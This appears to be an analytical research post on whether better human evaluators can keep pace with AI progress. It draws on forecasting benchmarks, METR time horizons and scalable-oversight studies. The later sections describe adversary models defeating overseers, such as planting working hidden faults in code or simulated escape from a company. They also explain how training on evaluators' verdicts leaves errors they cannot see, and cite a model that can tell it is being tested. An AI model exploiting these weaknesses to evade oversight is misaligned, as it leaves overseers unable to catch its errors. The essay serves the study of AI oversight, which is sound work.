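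ForecastBench uses the 0 to 1 version of the Brier score, on which always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The Good Judgment Project's scores ran from 0 to 2 and covered different questions, so they can't be compared with ForecastBench's.

The human forecasts date from July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public, who each spent about an hour on 20 questions, and 39 superforecasters, who each had nine days to answer 20 questions. About halfway through, the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer extra questions. The researchers then took each group's median forecast on each of 200 questions. On average, 49 members of the public and 8 superforecasters answered each question.

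In the first results, the superforecaster median scored 0.096 and the public median 0.121. The best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 with access to the current market forecasts. The best AI score without them was 0.136.

### From a clear human lead to a tie

The superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024, while each new model answers later ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, therefore adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's Brier score. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.05 on a question where the market scored 0.04, and another scores 0.18 where the market scored 0.20. The first has the better raw score, but the second has the better adjusted score because it beat the market. For dataset questions, the institute estimates difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered.

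By October 2025, AI models had overtaken the public but not the superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports adjusted scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (lower is better). The public median had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation had them matching the superforecasters in November 2026.

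The institute then let outside teams enter AI systems with any tools they liked. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes the two systems that tied for second behind the superforecasters. Elon Musk's company xAI gave its model web search and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi, a forecasting company, built a system that breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models.

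| Date of estimate | Superforecasters' lead | Expected date of parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.020 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | 0.017 | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| March 2026 | 0.017 | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |

Parity seems to have come sooner than any of these central estimates. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

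A system can be statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters without being equally accurate. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as they are, it would do at least this badly against them by chance 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind systems, the figure is 14–16%, so they could easily be slightly worse than the superforecasters.

### What the superforecasters' lead was worth in AI progress

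The first results allow a rough conversion from human improvement into years of AI progress. The superforecaster median of 0.096 beat the public median of 0.121 by 0.025. At 0.016 a year, the best models would take about 1.6 years to improve by that much. Raw scores are suitable for comparing the two groups because both answered the same questions, so adjusting for difficulty would change both scores equally.

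| Questions | Superforecasters' lead over the public | AI improvement per year | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.025 | 0.016 | 19 months |
| Dataset | 0.035 | 0.020 | 21 months |
| Market | 0.015 | 0.015 | 12 months |
| Market, with models not shown prices | 0.015 | 0.036 | 5 months |

The last row is the least reliable, because the human forecasters could see the prices and those models could not.

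The overall figure hardly depends on the choice of scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds propose the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 and a perfect one scores 100. On this index, the superforecasters led the public by about 3.8 points, and the best AI systems gained 2.4 points in a year. At that rate, gaining 3.8 points again takes about 1.6 years.

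The 19 months reflect more than selection, since the superforecasters also had more time and could discuss the questions. They also leave out some of the benefit of pooling, because both scores come from group medians and the public's groups were about six times as large. A typical member of the public working alone would probably have scored worse than 0.121, so the combined gain from selection and pooling was probably more than 19 months, but we can't tell from the medians how much more.

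Later results suggest that 19 months is about right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given market forecasts, was about level with the public in summer 2024, and two years later the institute reported that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters. This is only a rough check, because the later systems had search tools and combined several forecasts, so the comparison doesn't measure the models' progress alone.

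It took a large tournament to find the first superforecasters, but AI systems went from the level of an ordinary crowd to that of superforecasters in about two years.

### Objections to the parity finding

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score still dates from 2024. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the superforecasters in the study worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that even the company's smallest commissions typically involve at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the average in the study.

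The objection has some merit, although the company has a commercial interest in the answer and the superforecasters did have a discussion stage. Superforecasters in the original tournament revised their forecasts often, so a single forecast leaves out much of what they do well. The age of the human score also matters because GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common. The institute has to compare forecasters like these through models that answered questions in between, and it acknowledges that the comparison gets less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

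Another objection is that AI systems can score well by copying market prices, without being able to forecast. GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. But the superforecasters saw prices too, and some mentioned them when explaining their forecasts.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether forecasters did better than copying the market price. It subtracted the market's Brier score from each forecaster's, so lower is better, and copying the price on the day forecasts were due would score 0. Copying the price given in the question, which was ten days old, would score about 0.008. Cassi's system scored −0.022 and the superforecasters −0.017, so copying alone can't explain either result.

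Cassi's system uses market prices. When its forecast differs greatly from the market's, a language model reviews and may change the forecast, a step that improved an earlier version's score by nearly 0.01. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market, while superforecasters have consistently beaten it. Interest-rate decisions are one narrow subject, but the result raises the possibility that AI systems would do worse where there is no market to consult.

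A further problem is that the best of many forecasters has usually been lucky. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price and found that 442 were significantly worse. About 90 could plausibly have been as accurate as the market. If all 90 were, about two would still look significantly better by chance, and two did: Cassi's system and the superforecasters. None of the 527 was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

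Dominus defends looking at the superforecasters and Cassi's system separately because others had already singled them out. That reason holds for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it already ranked first on market questions. That rank could be partly luck, so the system needs a second test on new questions. Good Judgment describes an earlier false alarm of this kind. In March 2026, four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions, but only one still did in April. But by July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that preliminary table, which makes chance a less convincing explanation for the July result.

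A commenter on the EA Forum version of *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that the comparison is unfair to AI because it sets a single model against the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This was a fair criticism of the 2025 results, but it applies less to the later systems, since those from xAI and Cassi also combine several forecasts.

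### Professional forecasters against teams of bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids several of these problems by giving people and AI systems the same questions at about the same time. In spring 2026, ten of its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their records on the site, answered 99 questions that AI forecasting systems, or bots, also answered. The Pros had three days per question and could see and comment on one another's forecasts. The bots had 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

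Metaculus compares the median forecast of the Pros with that of the ten best bots. It chooses those bots by their results on other questions, so being lucky on the shared questions can't get a bot into the team. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team scores

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

If the bots gave a 60% probability to what happened and the Pros gave it 75%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8), or about −22. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. The last column below converts each average score back into a ratio of probabilities.

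| Round | Bot team's average score | Pros significantly ahead? | Bots' probability relative to Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | Almost 100% |

The bots fell further behind the Pros until mid-2025, then nearly caught up by spring 2026. In July 2026, Good Judgment was still citing Metaculus as evidence that the Pros led by a large margin. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result in September, and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* followed on 1 December. The Pros may still have a small advantage, since the 95% confidence interval for the spring score runs from −4.9 to 2.4.

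The best individual people still outperformed the best individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, Pros took the top four places but only six of the top ten. Bot teams also needed careful selection, as human crowds do. In summer, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, are less informative because luck plays a large part in them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, only two of the ten best people in the spring Cup were also in the top ten partway through the summer one. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in August. De Neufville works with Preseen, which builds such systems, but a year earlier he wrote that AI could not compete with the best human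 forecasters.

### Harder kinds of forecast

Most questions in these comparisons are about what will happen. An evaluator who judges an AI system's plan has to predict what would happen if someone followed it, which is a conditional forecast. AI systems may be further behind people on these forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers Alexander spoke to believed that the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. The researchers were working on a new test.

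Karger and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2024 with questions about pairs of events, such as whether the stock market will hit a record and the US will enter a recession. The best model scored 0.130. Superforecasters did not answer these questions, but the researchers estimated a score of 0.076 for them by combining their forecasts for the two events as if the events were unrelated. People could have done better still by considering how the events affect each other. The models in that test are long out of date, so the size of the gap may have changed.

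Both people and AI systems have been poor at forecasting AI progress. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the famous Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A single surprise does not show that 5% was unreasonable, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

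## How much AI progress better evaluators offset

In forecasting, the superforecasters' advantage over the public equaled about 19 months of AI progress. A rougher estimate is possible for work such as code and experiments, because METR measures AI ability by an amount of skilled human work.

### The length of task an AI system can complete

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how this is measured. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which the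 curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard a task the system can manage rather than how long the system works, since it is usually several times faster than a person.

A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Similarly, someone who can judge a hundred short programs in a week may be unable to judge one program that took a week to write.

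Using its current set of 228 tasks, METR estimates a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The horizon of the leading systems has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. The doubling time is 196 days if the trend starts in 2019 instead, and 89 days if it starts in 2024.

The measure is least reliable for the best systems. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. If that horizon had kept doubling every 131 days from February, the best systems would have reached about 55 hours by early December.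 Starting from the ends of the interval gives a range of 24 to 300 hours.

METR's doubling time seems more trustworthy than its time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A consistent error in the human times, however, could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

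METR's original tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most work lacks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks inside the company. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but only a quarter of the complex coding tasks for running models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

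METR has begun to test less tidy work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring arguments is an evaluator's job, so people may keep their lead in evaluation for longer than the software tasks suggest.

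### Whether the pace is changing

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a second measure of the pace of AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

Progress inside the companies may be faster than public models show. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026): since October 2025, Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for the assessment but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

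The forum commenter dprkay (2026) estimates in *dprkay's Shortform* that the trend for Anthropic's models on METR's graph is 29 index points a year, or about 10 points every four months. The commenter thinks the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. This is an informal reading of a graph, but it shows that the public data only loosely constrain the answer.

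The index compares models with one another, so it can't show how many months of AI progress an improvement in human evaluators offsets. But it is evidence that a doubling time measured up to the end of 2025 may already be too long.

### From longer tasks to months gained

Suppose evaluators can judge work reliably up to some length L, and the AI system's horizon is now H and doubles every D days. After t days the horizon is H × 2^(t/D). It reaches L when

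t = D × log₂(L / H)

If better evaluators can judge tasks k times as long, L becomes kL, and the horizon takes longer to reach it by

time gained = D × log₂(k)

H no longer appears in the formula, so the time gained would be the same if every horizon were 2.3 times too long, or even 33 times, as long as the doubling time is right.

| Evaluators can judge tasks | D = 44 days | D = 89 days | D = 131 days | D = 196 days |
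|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as long | 1 month | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 10 times as long | 5 months | 10 months | 14 months | 21 months |
| 100 times as long | 10 months | 19 months | 29 months | 43 months |

The 44-day column assumes that growth in time horizons sped up from the 89-day rate by as much as METR found for Anthropic's overall capabilities. The 196-day column may be more accurate for messy work, if Naam is right that progress there is slower.

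The formula also assumes that each doubling in length is equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems, while outside that range each doubling added roughly the same difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Evaluators who learned to judge half-hour tasks instead of three-minute ones would have gained far less than 14 months. The best systems are now well past that range, so the problem mainly affects what an organiser can learn about longer work from small experiments with short items.

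Another assumption is that the evaluators' limit stays fixed while the AI system improves. Training can make this false, because it may change the errors the system makes.

### A combined estimate

An organiser needs k to use the formula, but the experiments on evaluators report hit rates, correlations and d′. The estimates below convert these measures into k. They are new calculations, not published results, and several inputs are guesses.

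The calculation needs an estimate of how much an evaluator's d′ falls when a task doubles in length but the time for checking it stays the same. Radiologists reading at double speed face a similar constraint. In the pilot experiment, reading twice as fast raised major misses from 10% to 27%, which would lower d′ by about 0.66 if false alarms stayed the same. The calculation uses a smaller drop of 0.5 because those readers were badly rushed. Under this assumption, raising d′ by 0.5 lets evaluators judge tasks of twice the length as accurately as they judged the shorter ones.

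The starting point is a d′ of 1.13, the level of Dong's experts, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.4 between people.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting d′ | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Selection | +0.29 | +0.42 | +0.64 |
| Training | 0 | +0.08 | +0.30 |
| Twice as much time | 0 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Teams | +0.10 | × 1.2 | × 1.41 |
| Final d′ | 1.52 | 2.26 | 3.63 |
| Increase in task length (k) | 1.7 | 4.8 | 32 |
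| Time gained at 131 days per doubling | 3 months | 10 months | 22 months |

For selection, the low estimate assumes choosing the top 10% of candidates on a standard test whose scores correlate at 0.41 with performance on the real work. The middle estimate assumes choosing the top 10% on a sample of the work itself, which raises the correlation to 0.60. The high estimate uses the same work sample but assumes choosing only the top 1%.

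The training figures come from the *BMJ* trial. If training did not change the rate of false alarms, the extra errors that trained reviewers found amount to a rise in d′ of 0.30 on the second paper and about 0.17 on the third. The low estimate assumes that training only made reviewers more willing to object.

In the low estimate, evaluators were not rushed, so extra time adds nothing. In the high estimate, doubling their time fully offsets doubling the length of the task. The estimates for teams range from the small gain in d′ from adding a second radiologist to the 1.4-fold gain for Bahrami's well-matched pairs.

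Adding every reported gain in full would count some of them twice. Training and teamwork both work largely by reducing noise, so the middle estimate keeps only half the training gain. Formulas also remove noise, and checklists remind people of the same checks a course would teach, so neither has its own row. Stimulants and extra years of education would add too little to matter. Proof checkers don't fit the table because they remove the limit on length for any claim with an exact statement.

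With false alarms held at 10%, the evaluators would go from catching 44% of errors to catching about 59% in the low case, 84% in the middle case and 99% in the high case. The high case is probably out of reach, because everything would have to go well at once and a team that shares blind spots could not catch 99% of errors however capable its members were.

The answer depends heavily on the guess about how fast d′ falls as tasks get longer. If d′ falls by only 0.25 with each doubling of task length, the middle estimate rises from 10 months to 17, and if it falls by a whole point, the estimate drops to 6. An organiser can measure this rate by planting errors in tasks of several lengths, giving evaluators the same time for each, and recording d′ at each length.

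The three estimates depend just as much on the pace of AI progress. They are 2, 7 and 15 months with a doubling time of 89 days, and 1, 3 and 7 months with a doubling time of 44 days.

Forecasting offers a partial check on these estimates. The 19-month figure from forecasting is close to the high estimate, and the superforecasters did combine selection with extra time and discussion. But world events don't adapt to forecasters' weaknesses, so forecasting may be an unusually favourable case.

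### The kind of task matters as well as the gap

Time horizons treat evaluation as if the AI system were indifferent to the verdict. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied contests in which one AI model tries to defeat oversight and another tries to stop it. They gave each model an Elo rating as an overseer and a separate one as an adversary. The overseer's chance of winning is

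1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins 9% of the time, and gaining 100 points raises that to 15%.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. They expected a rating in a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once better play was impossible. The slope of the rising part, which shows how much general ability helps in that role, differed greatly between the four games.

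| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Adversary's rating as general ability rises | Oversight success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden faults in code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape from a company | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

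The success rates are theoretical estimates for the best possible chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. The debate figure looks much better than it is, because a judge picking a side at random would be right half the time.

The same human improvement could offset AI progress for years on one task and only months on another, depending on the adversary's slope. Suppose better evaluators gain 100 rating points at a task, and AI systems gain 200 points of general ability a year. If the adversary's slope is 1, its rating at the task also rises by 200 points a year and cancels the gain in six months. With a slope of 2 that takes three months, and with a slope of 0.1 it takes five years. Organisers therefore get more from good evaluators by assigning them to tasks where greater general ability does little to help a model get past them.

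In the coding game, the slope was steep because more capable models were more likely to produce hidden faults that worked. Those working faults were no harder to detect than the ones weaker models produced.

All the players were AI models, so the slopes for overseers don't directly measure how people would perform. Engels and colleagues also told the models to act as adversaries, and their games are much simpler than real oversight. Even in the simulated escape, players only described their actions to a narrator. The models are now old, and their successors could have different slopes. The games are better evidence that slopes vary between tasks than of the slope for any particular task.

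### How far checking is easier than producing

Evaluators don't need to be as capable as the system they judge if checking work is easier than doing it. For example, people who couldn't solve a sudoku can still check that a completed one follows the rules.

The time-horizon formula can account for checking work being faster than producing it. If checking takes a tenth as long, an evaluator with one hour can check ten hours' work. This offsets log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings of AI's time horizon, which take about 14 months at the current pace. But evaluators already have this advantage, so an organiser can't count it as a new gain. It delays the point at which AI overtakes the evaluators but doesn't slow AI's progress towards it.

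The advantage can grow if checking time rises more slowly than production time. A proof checker is the extreme case, because a person only has to check the statement being proved, which need not get longer as the proof does. An organiser may therefore gain more by getting a developer to produce work in a form that is easy to check than by making the evaluators slightly better.

Approving a program can take more checking than rejecting it, though. An evaluator can reject a program once she finds one input on which it fails, but to approve it she has to rule out failures on all the inputs that matter, which can take longer than writing the program did. Approval is also the verdict that lets an error through. The mistake in GPT-6 Astra's experiment for Epoch was easy to understand once someone pointed it out, but hard to find.

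### Judging results without following the reasoning

People can often evaluate a system by the results of its work. A spectator who doesn't understand a chess program's moves can still see that it wins. Forecasting tournaments score forecasts against what happened, whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning. For tasks like these, an evaluator's ability hardly limits which AI systems they can judge.

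This works if the result arrives soon, is easy to recognise, and does no serious harm when it is bad. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on keeping very capable AI safe fails the last condition. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do this research and help people decide whether the next generation of agents is safe to use. If people wrongly conclude that a system is safe, they may start using it before any result corrects them. By contrast, physicists believed for decades in an invisible medium that carried light, but this did little damage before experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up.

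Developers therefore rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. The tests have clear results, but someone still has to judge how much those results show about a system's behaviour in situations too dangerous to try. Bowkis and colleagues call this kind of judgement fuzzy, because it has no clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. They contrast it with crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem. They consider some fuzzy tasks easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a picture. The dangerous ones are those that people consistently misjudge.

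So the results-based argument holds best for the crisp work that proof checkers and automated tests already help with. Evaluators' own ability matters most for the remaining work, where nobody has measured k.

### A one-off gain against continued growth

If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows about sevenfold in a year. To keep pace, evaluators would have to judge tasks seven times as long after one year and almost fifty times as long after two. No method of improving evaluators has shown gains close to that. Selecting again from the same applicants finds few people better than those already chosen, and repeating an hour's training doesn't double its benefit.

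This objection shows that better evaluators cannot keep up with AI indefinitely, but it is weaker against the aim of gaining time. Ten months could be enough to finish an inspection, build a better test or develop a tool that depends less on human ability. How useful the extra time is depends on what people do with it, because an organiser who changes nothing else will be in the same position ten months later.

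Some jobs also don't get longer as AI improves. If a company needs people to check two-page medical summaries, a better evaluator stays useful as long as the summaries contain errors she can recognise. Measuring a small gain in months of AI progress could also understate its importance if the gain lifts judges over a threshold like the one Irving and Askell proposed for debate.

### Models trained against their evaluators

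The conversion assumes that evaluators who can judge eight-hour tasks done by today's models will be able to judge tasks of the same length done by next year's model. Training models on the evaluators' verdicts makes this doubtful, even if no model is trying to deceive anyone.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a batch of work. Evaluators can never see 20 of them and catch 70% of the other 80, or 56% of the total. Training on their verdicts then removes three-quarters of the visible errors and none of the invisible ones. The model now makes 40 errors, 20 of each kind, and the evaluators catch 14, or 35%. They miss a larger share of the improved model's errors even though they are just as good at catching visible ones.

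Better evaluators reduce this effect. If the evaluators had been blind to only 10 of the original errors, the same training would have left about 32 errors instead of 40, and they would catch nearly half of those. Improving evaluators before training can therefore bring a benefit that a later audit by the same people would not, because it changes the model as well as their verdict on it.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-generated research to be similarly concentrated, and some to be unlike the mistakes people make. In one of their examples, an agent gives a file such an obvious name that the model under test can tell it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. Some research might eventually depend on concepts that no reviewer can understand.

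They also worry about errors that many studies share. Suppose each of ten studies has a 30% chance of missing that a model is dangerous. If the studies fail independently, the chance that all ten miss the danger is about 6 in a million. But if all ten depend on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that ruins every study, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. Evaluators could check each study well in isolation and still reach a badly overconfident conclusion.

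Bowkis and colleagues discuss selecting and training judges, better review procedures and structured discussion, and conclude that these will probably not be enough because human judgement is fundamentally limited. They argue from how training works and from known model failures, and ran no new experiment to measure the size of the effect. But in Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators caught a smaller share of errors after the model was trained, most clearly in the programming study.

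The formula can allow for this. If training halves the length of task that evaluators can judge every A days while the horizon doubles every D days, the two approach each other faster, and

time gained = log₂(k) / (1/D + 1/A)

If D is 131 days and A is 262 days, each doubling of k offsets 87 days of AI progress instead of 131, and the middle estimate falls from 10 months to between 6 and 7. Nobody has measured A. It would be very large for a model that never trains on human verdicts or imitations of them, which is one reason to use some evaluators' judgements only for audits and never for training.

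### More output than people can read

Even excellent evaluators have limited time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use several coding agents at once, contribute code faster and run more experiments, while people still judge which results to pursue. In the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart reports Epoch AI's upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If each agent produced one item a day that took ten minutes to review, reviewing everything would take about 42 million people working eight hours a day.

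Hiring more evaluators helps only briefly. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If AI output grew at the same rate, doubling the number of evaluators would offset nine months of growth. Hiring that many people would also mean accepting weaker candidates. Bowkis and colleagues add that people under pressure to review large amounts of AI work are more likely to miss mistakes.

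Evaluators can estimate how often a system makes mistakes by checking a random sample, which doesn't have to grow with the system's output. If 2% of items are faulty, accurately checking a random sample of 1,000 items gives the error rate to within about 0.9 percentage points, whether the system produced a hundred thousand items or a hundred million. Better evaluators are well worth having for this work, because a few of them can check the whole sample and any errors they miss would make the system look safer than it is.

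Sampling fails when a single bad item could do great harm. A 1% sample of a system's output has a 99% chance of leaving out any particular dangerous item. Something, usually another AI system, has to pick out such items for a person to read.
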